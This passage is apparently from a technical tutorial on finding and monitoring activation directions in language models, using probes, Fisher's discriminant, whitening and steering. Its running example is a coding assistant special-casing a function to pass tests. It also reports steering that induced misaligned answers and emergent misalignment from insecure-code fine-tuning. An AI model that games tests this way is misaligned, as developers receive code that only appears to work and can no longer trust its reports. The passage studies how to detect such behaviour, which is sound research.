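The word-clue vector had a stronger effect than the multiple-choice vector where an effect was wanted, and a weaker one where it wasn't. This is a little surprising, since none of the clue lists contains a refusal or a flattering answer. The comparison doesn't show that the format is responsible, because the word-clue vector also averages three different contrasts and the multiple-choice vector doesn't. Wang and colleagues call the results on behaviour preliminary.

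### Does the contrast capture what the model was told or what it does?

A weakness of contrasting instructions is that a model can represent that it was told to be reckless without acting recklessly. Nadaf acknowledges this limit: "A difference in conditioning is not a difference in behavior". The gap is especially clear in his method because the model produces the same neutral answer on both sides of the contrast.

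A result from Clark shows that opposite instructions can produce the same average behaviour. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter open model, answered moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicted with other values. Its average score for favouring the honest option was 0.3 without an instruction and −0.4 whether it was told to be honest or dishonest, though individual answers may have differed. The two prompts contain different words, so they would normally give different activations, but a direction built from them would not represent a difference in average honesty.

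A direction derived from instructions can still affect behaviour. Nadaf added the persona subspace to the unmodified model's activations, without a reckless system prompt, and judged its answers to unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers (harmful or hostile to human interests) rose from 0% to 45.4% at the highest strength in the planned range, while a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

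He also tested a model that misbehaved without being told to, because it had been fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow area. Removing the subspace while this model wrote its answers reduced misalignment by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining misbehaviour had other causes or whether the removal was too weak.

For a coding assistant, the important case is special-casing without instructions, since no developer asks for it. To test whether a direction represents the instruction or the behaviour, a researcher can compare runs where the model was told to special-case but repaired the function with runs where it special-cased without being told. If the projection onto the direction is high only in the first kind of run, the direction represents the instruction. Deception probes built from instructed lies may likewise detect the instruction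 to lie rather than the deception.

### Which contrast would isolate special-casing?

The table applies each construction to the leap-year function and adds the natural alternative of letting the model write both patches.

| Contrast | Leap-year version | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite answers | "Which patch would you submit?", followed by one letter or the other | The letter, and whether the answer is right |
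| Opposite instructions, no answer | An order to pass the tests by any means or to repair the function, read before the patch begins | The instruction, which the model may not follow |
| Opposite instructions, same text | The same two orders, each followed by the century-rule patch | The instruction, with no special-casing on either side |
| Word clues | "Code, test, bug" plus either "hard-coded, exception" or "general, rule" | The vocabulary, with no task and no patch |
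| The model's own patches | Two patches sampled from one prompt, one of each kind | The length and wording of the patches |

Only the last contrast is certain to contain special-casing by the model itself, but it also controls the text least. The researcher can't avoid this by reading the activations earlier, because both runs start from the same prompt and their activations are identical until the first token that differs.

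Another design keeps the function, tests and patch fixed and changes only the task description. Suppose a festival takes place in every year divisible by four except 1900, when the organisers cancelled it. A function meant to report festival years can have the same code and the same four tests as the leap-year function. A line that returns False for 1900 is a correct repair for the festival function but special-casing for the leap-year function.

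Nadaf recounts a well-known use of the same idea, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions. The misalignment largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

The festival pair also has confounds. The subject changes, but this matters less if every pair uses different subjects, because the effect then averages out. The festival description also has to mention 1900, so the leap-year description should mention it too, perhaps as an example of a year that wasn't a leap year. Even then, special-casing is confounded with ordinary error, because the patch is wrong in only one of the two tasks. The model is also reading a patch that it may never have written. A sensible approach would be to find the direction with controlled pairs like these, then test it on patches the model writes without being told how.

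### Differences that nobody thought of

All these contrasts start from a behaviour that somebody has named. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that labels and contrastive prompts therefore favour concepts that are familiar and easy to annotate. They instead start from groups of outputs and look for the concepts that explain them.

In the main example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for doctors and lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in between, it answers yes more often for men. The model's behaviour therefore falls into four groups that depend on two concepts, occupation and gender, and the method has to find both without labels for either.

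Goyal and colleagues train a small network that compresses the model's final-layer activation into $d$ numbers, $\hat z$, from which a simple classifier must be able to predict the behaviour group. This requirement alone does not separate the concepts, because a classifier that can use occupation and gender can equally well use their sum and difference. Prediction therefore fixes the true concepts $z$ only up to $\hat z = Az + b'$, where $A$ can mix them and $b'$ is a constant shift.

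A second training objective prevents the mixing. For two groups $k$ and $l$, the method looks for a pair of examples whose representations differ in only one number:

$$\hat z_l \approx \hat z_k + \hat\delta_{kl}, \qquad \hat\delta_{kl}\ \text{has one nonzero entry}.$$

Changing only the occupation should therefore change only one of the learned numbers, whereas in the version with sums and differences it would change both. Goyal and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale, under two assumptions. First, the log-odds of the behaviour groups must be linear in the concepts. Second, each concept must have a pair of groups where changing that concept alone is sometimes enough to move an example from one group to the other, and changing any other single concept is never enough.

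They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers, so the true concepts were known. A disentanglement score of 1 means each learned number depends on at most one concept. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.86, compared with 0.05 for a version without the one-number constraint. The two SAE features that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49 in any layer, or 0.66 with a larger SAE, though those SAEs weren't trained for this task.

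Goyal and colleagues then applied the method to refusals, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. The method arranged the prompts along two axes, which the researchers interpret as harmfulness and topic. This evidence is weaker because the true concepts are unknown and the researchers did not test whether intervening on the axes changed refusals.

The method also needs more human input than "unsupervised" suggests. An expert or a clustering algorithm has to define the behaviour groups, and clustering output probabilities is unlikely to separate special-casing from repair. In the biography experiment, the researchers chose the network's settings by disentanglement score, which requires knowing the true concepts, and then reused those settings for refusals. They acknowledge that the assumption about single concepts is hard to verify.

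The coding assistant also faces the limit that the proof requires more behaviour groups than concepts. With only two groups, special-casing and repair, the proof covers one concept, no more than an ordinary probe provides. To find more concepts, the developer would need to distinguish more behaviours, such as editing the tests or giving up. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, relax a different requirement by learning from data in which several unknown concepts vary at once.

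### Practical checks

Length and topic are the easiest confounds to balance. A researcher can match lengths within each pair, as Wang and colleagues do, or make the special-casing patch the longer one in half of the pairs. Training a classifier on length and word counts alone is a simple way to check the balance. If it can distinguish the two sides of the pairs, a direction in the activations may reflect the same information. Statistical methods can remove some confounds afterwards, but only if someone has measured them.

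Both sides of a contrast should also come from the same source. To measure behaviour, Nadaf took pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from the same pool of fine-tuned models and matched their lengths. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the two sides would also have differed in writing style. Similarly, comparing special-casing patches from one coding assistant with repairs from another would partly measure which assistant wrote them.

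The wording needs to vary from pair to pair. If every instruction contains the word "cheat", that word is part of $k$. An earlier version of Nadaf's style contrast had a related problem because it used the same formal and casual prompts in every domain. The resulting subspaces were nearly identical across domains, which made style look more consistent than it was. He then replaced the single pair with 12.

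Finally, the test set should include hard negatives, which superficially resemble the unwanted behaviour but aren't examples of it. For refusal, Wang and colleagues used ordinary requests in a similar style. For special-casing, good candidates are the festival function with its legitimate exception for 1900, a repair whose comments warn against hard-coded values, and an honest but buggy attempt at the century rule. A high score on the festival function would suggest that the direction responds to the line of code. If the commented repair scores high, the direction probably responds to talk about special-casing. If the buggy attempt scores high, it probably responds to errors in general.

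## How are contrastive examples turned into a single direction?

Once the examples exist, the simplest way to combine them is to average the activations on each side and subtract. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation for special-casing and $\mu_0$ the average for repair, the difference of means is

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

One way to get a single direction is to subtract the mean activation of one set of examples from the mean activation of the other. For matched pairs, this difference of means equals the average of the differences within the pairs, but it also works on two unmatched sets. Contrastive activation addition steers along this direction. The difference of means ignores how much the activations vary within each class, and this variation affects how well a direction separates the two behaviours.

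### Gap and spread

The discriminability index $d'$ compares the gap between the classes with the spread inside them. Along a direction $w$ it is

$$d'(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the pooled within-class covariance, the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries are the covariances between them. The numerator is the gap between the class means after projection onto $w$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the projections within a class. Making $w$ longer multiplies both by the same factor, so only the direction of $w$ matters.

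If the projections of both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC $= \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, a $d'$ of 1 to 0.76 and a $d'$ of 3 to 0.98.

Take activations with only two numbers, and suppose that the class means differ by (1, 1). Within each class the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated. Along the difference of means, the gap is 1 + 1 = 2 and the variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so

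$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.63.$$

The first axis alone has a $d'$ of 1. Adding the second axis with equal weight makes the separation worse, because it increases the spread within each group more than the gap between the group means.

### Fisher's discriminant

The statistician Ronald Fisher published a better choice in 1936. Fisher's discriminant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance:

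$$w_F = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

To see why this maximises $d'$, write $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$. Then

$$d'(w) = \frac{u \cdot (\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu)}{\lVert u \rVert},$$

which is the length of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$ times the cosine of its angle with $u$. The cosine is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and that happens when $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. In the two-number example, Fisher's direction is (1, 1/9). The gap along it is 10/9 and the variance is 1 + 9/81 = 10/9, so $d' = \sqrt{10/9} \approx 1.05$. The noisy axis still contributes a little, but with a ninth of the weight.

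The two directions coincide when every direction has the same variance within the classes, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states. Real activations can be far from meeting this condition. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared the two directions on prompts where a model followed either its system prompt or the user. Both separated the two outcomes cleanly, but the directions were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.022, compared with a cosine of 0.78 in the two-number example.

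Correlations move Fisher's direction further from the difference in means. Suppose the classes differ only on the first axis, with a mean difference of (1, 0), and the two numbers each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Fisher's direction is then proportional to (1, −0.9). The classes don't differ on the second number, but subtracting it cancels most of the noise in the first, which raises $d'$ from 1 to 2.29. This helps a monitor, but steering along (1, −0.9) would also change the second number, which is unrelated to the behaviour.

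Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off by moving gradually from one direction to the other. They used

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, and a small one gives Fisher's direction if $\Sigma$ has an inverse. With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so some $\lambda$ above zero is necessary anyway. In the two-number example the average variance is 5, and setting $\lambda$ to 5 gives a $d'$ of 0.88, between the two extremes.

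The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, when side effects on unrelated text were equal, the best direction for detection had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the models' answers as the difference of means did.

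### When the confound has the smaller spread

If the variance on the second axis falls from 9 to 1/9, Fisher's direction becomes (1, 9) and its $d'$ rises to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The second axis gets nine times the weight of the first because the two classes barely overlap on it.

This is harmful if the second axis is a confound. Suppose it represents patch length, and the special-casing patches happened to be longer in the examples used to find the direction. Later, special-casing patches and repairs have the same average length, so the mean difference becomes (1, 0). The table compares both directions before and after this change.

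| Variance on the length axis | Direction | $d'$ on the original examples | $d'$ when length no longer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Difference of means (1, 1) | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 9 | Fisher (1, 1/9) | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1/9 | Difference of means (1, 1) | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 1/9 | Fisher (1, 9) | 3.16 | 0.32 |

Fisher's direction gives some protection against a confound that varies a lot within each class, but it makes the problem worse when the confound varies little. In the last row, the direction that looked best by far is one of the two worst in later use. If special cases later tend to be the shorter patches, with a mean difference of (1, −1), that direction's $d'$ falls to −2.53 and it ranks most repairs above most special cases.

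Fixed wording is a typical low-variance confound: if each class has its own prompt template, Fisher's direction will favour the wording.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, applies the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. It uses the plain difference of means on all other datasets.

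### Whitening

Many researchers fit a logistic probe instead of computing either formula. With normally distributed classes, equal covariances and unlimited data, the probe finds Fisher's direction, as *The Geometry of Truth* proves. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually separate the training examples perfectly. If the penalty on its weights is small, it then approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that puts every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side:

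$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for special-casing and −1 for repair, and the activations $x_i$ are centred on zero.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why this classifier leans on features with high variance. Suppose one number is about 1 for special-casing and −1 for repair, while patch length gives values of about 5 and −5. The classifier can satisfy the constraints with a weight of 1 on the behaviour or a weight of 0.2 on length. The squared weights are 1 and 0.04, so length is 25 times cheaper. In general, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the data along its $k$-th principal direction (the principal directions are perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated), and let $v_k$ be the classifier's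 weight after rescaling that direction to variance 1. Then

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

and weight on a high-variance direction costs little.

The classifier may still rely on length even if the examples include a few short special cases or long repairs. With thousands of other numbers available, it can put each of these on the correct side by fitting accidental noise.

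Whitening removes the difference in penalty between high- and low-variance directions. It centres the activations, rotates them onto the principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all variances equal 1 and all correlations equal 0. The max-margin classifier then minimises $\sum_k v_k^2$, where $v_k$ is the weight on whitened coordinate $k$. Standardisation scales each original coordinate separately and leaves the correlations in place, so it removes only part of the difference.

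Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on the final-layer representations of image and text classifiers. They scored each probe on the group where it performed worst, as Lee and colleagues did with their bird photographs.

| Benchmark | Label | Confound | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Up 13.5 percentage points |
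| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Significant gain |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | No significant change |

On Waterbirds, whitening also beat standardisation by 23.6 points. The method needs no labels for the confound and works without anyone knowing that there is one. But it assumes that the confound has high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not have high variance, and that they may also be needed to judge whether sentences contradict each other. Whitening added less to methods that already correct for confounds. Compared with no preprocessing, it improved two of three such methods on Waterbirds, while most changes on the other benchmarks were insignificant and one was a loss of 0.8 points.

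Whitening also has the weakness of Fisher's discriminant, for a mathematical reason. With more dimensions than examples and equally many examples per class, the whitened max-margin classifier has an exact solution,

$$w = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\hat\Sigma^{+} X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ contains the centred activations, $\hat\Sigma$ is their overall covariance and $\hat\Sigma^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts it along the directions where the data vary and ignores the others. For balanced classes, $X^\top y$ is $n/2$ times the difference of means, so the solution is an inverse covariance times the mean difference, as in Fisher's formula. Whitening removes the bias towards high-variance confounds but can amplify low-variance ones. It can also amplify low-variance noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances before dividing by them.

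### Contrastive covariance steering

Contrastive covariance steering uses examples of other behaviours to decide which directions to discard. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, introduced it. (Its initials are also those of contrast-consistent search, an older method that looks for a truth direction in pairs of opposite statements without using labels.)

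The method needs several classes of examples. For the coding assistant these could be special-casing, editing the tests, giving up and repairing the function. It builds a direction for one target class $t$ as follows:

1. Average the class means to get the grand mean $\mu_G$, and compute the target's displacement from it, $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$.
2. For each class $c$, compute the scatter matrix $S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$. It combines the variation within the class, $\Sigma_c$, with the distance of the class from the grand mean.
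3. Subtract the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight $r$:

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{others}}.$$

4. Find the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $W$ that maximise $\operatorname{tr}(W^\top A_t W)$. These are the eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues, and they span the directions where the target's scatter most exceeds $r$ times that of the other classes.
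5. Project the displacement onto them: $v_t = W W^\top \delta_t$.

Steering then adds $v_t$ to the activations in the usual way, at one layer.

The two-number example shows the effect. Put special-casing at (1, 1) from the grand mean and two other behaviours both at (−0.5, −0.5), and give all three classes variances of 1 and 9. With $r = 2$, the scatter matrices give

$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix} - 2\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 9.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -8.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

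Its leading eigenvector is about (0.998, 0.062), and projecting (1, 1) onto it gives (1.06, 0.07), which removes nearly all of the second axis. With $r = 1$ the projection would remove nothing, because the leading eigenvector is then parallel to (1, 1). If the second variance is 1/9, the result for $r = 2$ is (0.54, 1.21), which favours the second axis much as Fisher's direction does.

The number of other classes matters a great deal. With only two classes, their displacements from the grand mean are equal and opposite, so at $r = 1$ the displacement terms cancel and $A_t = \Sigma_t - \Sigma_{\text{other}}$. The subspace then depends only on which directions vary more within the target class. A developer with only the two classes special-casing and repair would therefore lose much of the information the method uses. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steering towards varied concepts, adding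 5 to 10 other concepts to a single neutral class clearly improved the results, though 50 did worse than 20.

### The planted-topic test

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the projection removes a confound they had planted. They took ten AxBench concepts, grouped the examples into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic. They scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it combined the concept with fluency and relevance.

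| Direction | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean | Natural mixture | 0.565 |
| Displacement from the grand mean | One dominant topic | 0.306 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | One dominant topic | 0.543 |
| Oracle | One dominant topic | 0.583 |

The oracle used topic labels to find the topic direction $u$ and removed it from the displacement $\delta_t$ by computing $\delta_t - u(u^\top\delta_t)$. Contrastive covariance steering recovered most of the loss without these labels. Its vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction, compared with 0.849 for the unprojected displacement, so it had removed most of the topic component. The test is small, and about a tenth of the examples still came from other topics.

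### Results on three models

The larger comparison covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four domains: AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthful answers. Contrastive covariance steering scored higher than six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and domain. On AxBench, it scored 0.28 to 0.32 points above the best of them and 0.36 to 0.47 above the difference of means. Plain prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, scored higher than contrastive covariance steering on AxBench (0.97 against 0.78 on Llama) but lower on the other three domains.

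Part of the advantage came from tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept. With $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ everywhere, the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Adding only the projection to the ordinary difference of means raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points.

These gains don't all come from removing confounds. For three of the seven emotions on Llama, tuning selected $r = 0$, which switches off the penalty on other classes and leaves only the target's own main directions of variation. The lead also depends on how much quality loss is acceptable. In the personality tests, Xenos and colleagues counted only steering strengths at which fluency and relevance both exceeded 85 out of 100. At this cutoff, the method's average improvement over the unsteered models was 29%, compared with 24% for Linear-AcT, a competing method that transforms activations at several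 layers. At a cutoff of 90, the method's improvement fell to 17%, below Linear-AcT's 25%.

### A confound that always accompanies the behaviour

None of these methods can remove a confound that varies exactly with the behaviour in every available example. For the same reason, the probe could not tell correct code from code the engineer would approve. If one number represents special-casing, another represents patch length, and the two always change together, then swapping which number represents which leaves the examples unchanged. Their means, covariances, eigenvectors and all other statistics are also unchanged, so no method can use them to isolate special-casing.

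Choosing between these methods means guessing which axis is the confound. The max-margin classifier favours the axis with more variance, while Fisher's discriminant favours the one with less. Either guess may be right, but the examples aren't enough to confirm it.

Examples that break the pattern provide the missing information, although a few may not be enough. Holstege and colleagues derive how much a behaviour and a confound each contribute to the whitened classifier's score, for very many examples and even more dimensions:

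$$\text{behaviour: } \frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \text{confound: } \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 + \sigma^2.$$

$\sigma$ is the noise in each feature relative to its signal, and $\rho$ is the share of examples where the confound agrees with the label minus the share where it doesn't. Their theorem assumes that $\rho$ is below 1, but the formulas are also defined at $\rho = 1$. The table gives the behaviour's contribution first, then the confound's.

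| Examples where the confound agrees with the label | Little noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Much noise ($\sigma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 and 0.02 | 0.40 and 0.24 |
| 99.5% | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.34 and 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

When the behaviour and the confound agree in every example, both features get equal weight. If the features are clean, one exception in 200 examples is enough to give the behaviour three times the confound's weight, but if they are noisy, one exception barely changes the weights.

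The data in all the successful tests above included exceptions. About 5% of the Waterbirds training photographs show a bird against the less usual background for its type, and the planted-topic data kept about 10% of other topics. *The Geometry of Truth* added exceptions deliberately. In true statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", the city and the country are also closely associated, so a probe could detect association instead of truth. Inserting "not" makes the statement false without changing the association. Probes trained on both versions were more accurate on other datasets, though most of that improvement came from other statements containing "not".

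## How are individual features ranked by how well they separate two behaviours?

A direction such as the difference of means combines all the coordinates of an activation. To find out which individual neurons or SAE features differ between special-casing and repair, a researcher can score each one separately and keep the few with the highest scores. Each feature needs a single value per patch, which can be its value at one token, its average over all tokens or its maximum. If a feature is 5 on one token of a 100-token patch and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05 and its maximum is 5.

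Suppose three features have the following values.

| Feature | Special-casing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mean 20, standard deviation 4 | Mean 18, standard deviation 4 |
| B | Mean 1.4, standard deviation 0.2 | Mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.2 |
| C | 5 on 30% of patches, otherwise 0 | Always 0 |

Features A and B are normally distributed, as many neuron activations roughly are. C is more like an SAE feature, which is zero most of the time. The top-ranked feature depends on which score is used.

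### Scores based on means and order

The simplest score for feature $j$ is the mean difference,

$$s_j = \mu_{1j} - \mu_{0j},$$

where $\mu_{1j}$ is its average on special-casing and $\mu_{0j}$ its average on repair. It is 2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for C, so A comes first. Features with large values have an advantage here. Doubling all of A's values would double its score, but the two classes would overlap just as much as before.

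The discriminability index $d'$ divides the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation. This gives 0.5 for A and 3 for B. C has a variance of 5² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 5.25 on special-casing and 0 on repair, so its pooled standard deviation is √2.625, or about 1.62. Its $d'$ is therefore 0.93, and the ranking is now B, C, A.

The t statistic also takes the number of examples into account. With $n$ patches in each class,

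$$t_j = \frac{\mu_{1j} - \mu_{0j}}{s_{p,j}\sqrt{2/n}} = d'_j\sqrt{n/2},$$

where $s_{p,j}$ is the pooled standard deviation. The F statistic compares the variance between the class means with the variance inside the classes, and for two classes it equals $t^2$. With 50 patches per class, $t$ is 2.5, 15 and 4.6 for A, B and C, and $F$ is about 6, 225 and 21. If all features are measured on the same patches, ranking them by $F$ or by the size of $t$ or $d'$ gives the same order. But with 5,000 patches per class, A's $t$ rises to 25 while its $d'$ stays at 0.5. A high $t$ is strong evidence that the two means differ, and this can be true of a feature that barely separates the classes.

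AUROC uses only the order of the values:

$$\text{AUROC}_j = P(x_{1j} > x_{0j}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(x_{1j} = x_{0j}).$$

Here $x_{1j}$ is the feature's value on a random special-casing patch and $x_{0j}$ is its value on a random repair. The AUROC is 0.64 for A and 0.98 for B. C is higher on the special-casing patch in 30% of comparisons and tied in the other 70%, so its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Stretching a feature's scale doesn't change its AUROC, and one extreme value barely affects it. A feature that is lower on special-casing has an AUROC below 0.5, so researchers looking for both higher and lower features rank them by distance from 0.5.

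AUROC gives low scores to features that are usually zero. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of one class and never on the other, its AUROC is $0.5 + p/2$, which is only 0.525 when $p$ is 5%. AUROC also does not show a difference between A and C. A threshold on A that catches 30% of special cases would also flag about 15% of repairs, while C catches 30% and flags no repairs.

### Scores based on firing

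An SAE feature fires when its value is above zero. Let $p_1$ be the share of special-casing patches on which it fires and $p_0$ the share of repairs. The difference in firing frequency, $p_1 - p_0$, is 0.3 for C. It is close to 0 for A and B, which fire on almost every patch.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, scores firing with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For one feature it is

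$$j = H_b\!\left(\frac{p_1 + p_0}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H_b(p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H_b(p_0), \qquad H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The binary entropy $H_b(p)$ measures the uncertainty about an event of probability $p$, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. For C, the score is $H_b(0.15) - \tfrac{1}{2}H_b(0.3)$ = 0.61 − 0.44 = 0.17 bits. A and B score 0, so C ranks first.

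If the two classes are equally likely, this score equals the mutual information between class and firing, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Let $X$ be the class and $Z$ whether the feature fires. Then

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X).$$

When the two classes are equally common, the feature fires with overall probability $(p_1 + p_0)/2$, so $H(Z)$ is the first term of the score. Once the class is known, the remaining uncertainty is $H_b(p_1)$ half the time and $H_b(p_0)$ the other half, which gives the other two terms. When the classes are unequal, the score differs from the mutual information between firing and class. If only 1% of patches were special cases, knowing whether C fires would give only 0.02 bits about the class, while C's Jensen-Shannon score would still be 0.17.

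For the same difference in firing frequency, the score is higher when a feature never fires on one of the classes. Feature C fires on 30% of patches in one class and 0% in the other. A feature that fires on 65% and 35% has the same difference but scores only 0.07 bits.

Computing mutual information from each feature's full value, instead of only from whether it fires, gives about 0.04 bits for A, 0.76 for B and 0.17 for C, so B ranks first again. C led the firing ranking only because firing ignores the size of the value. If B counted as firing only above 1.1 instead of above 0, its firing score would be 0.65 bits.

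| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | **2** | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| $d'$ | 0.5 | **3** | 0.93 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | **0.98** | 0.65 |
| Difference in firing frequency | 0 | 0 | **0.3** |
| Jensen-Shannon score, in bits | 0 | 0 | **0.17** |
| Mutual information with the full value, in bits | 0.04 | **0.76** | 0.17 |

### Which ranking is the right one?

$d'$ and AUROC rank features correctly for a monitor that raises an alarm when a single feature exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.1 on B catches 93% of special cases and flags 7% of repairs, and no threshold on A or C performs nearly as well. AUROC is more reliable than $d'$ when the values are skewed or contain outliers.

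The mean difference answers a different question, namely which features account for the shift between the two average activations. An SAE's decoder is linear, so the shift in the average reconstruction is

$$\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 = \sum_j (\mu_{1j} - \mu_{0j})\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder column of feature $j$. If the columns have equal length, A contributes the most to this sum. The mean difference is also very quick to compute, which makes it a good first filter.

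Firing scores suit large SAEs. The one Morise uses has 65,536 features, of which at most 256 can be active for any one activation of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these features are zero on most examples of both classes, so their AUROCs cluster near 0.5. A firing score with a threshold of zero is useless for neurons that are almost never exactly zero.

C would also make a sound but incomplete warning sign. Its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is 100%, but its recall (the share of special cases it catches) is only 30%. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, high precision with low recall may mean that the feature is more specific than the label. For example, C might respond only to hard-coded years while other features cover other kinds of special-casing, which would be a case of feature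 splitting.

Three features like C would together catch 90% of the special cases if they fired on different ones, but only 30% if they fired on the same ones. Their individual scores are the same either way, so ranking features by those scores doesn't distinguish the two situations.

### Redundant features and features that work only together

For two features with indices $d_1$ and $d_2$ and a correlation $r$ within the classes, the best linear combination has

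$$d'^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1 - r^2}.$$

Suppose the next-best feature after B is nearly a copy of it, with a $d'$ of 2.9 and a correlation with B of 0.95. Adding it to B leaves the combined $d'$ at 3.00. Adding a feature that is uncorrelated with B and has a $d'$ of only 1.5 would raise the combined $d'$ to 3.35, yet ranking features one at a time would place this feature below the near-copy.

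A feature that is useless on its own can also help when combined with others, like the second number in the earlier example of correlated noise. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in the early layers of language models, where neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases jointly represent word pairs such as "social security".

Even a linear probe can miss combinations of features that separate right patches from wrong ones. Suppose the leap-year and festival tasks are each paired with both patches. The special case for 1900 is right only for the festival, and the century rule is right only for leap years, since it would cancel the festival in 2100. Suppose also that one feature fires on the festival task and another on the special case. If all four combinations of task and patch are equally common, each feature fires on half of the right patches and half of the wrong ones,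 so every score in the table above is at chance. The two features together determine whether a patch is right, but a linear probe can't find this relationship because it only adds up weighted values, and this problem needs something like their product.

### Selecting several features at once

Trying every combination of neurons is rarely possible. There are about 11 billion ways to choose 3 neurons from 4,096, and finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Gurnee and colleagues compare single-feature scores with two methods that choose neurons jointly.

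The first fits a logistic probe to all candidates with an L1 penalty, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the first sum by more than $\lambda$ per unit, so most weights are zero if $\lambda$ is large. Once B has a weight, its near-copy has little left to contribute and usually gets none. If two features are exact copies, the penalty doesn't favour either, which is one reason such selections can be unstable. Like the max-margin classifier, the penalty favours features with a large spread, so researchers usually standardise the features first.

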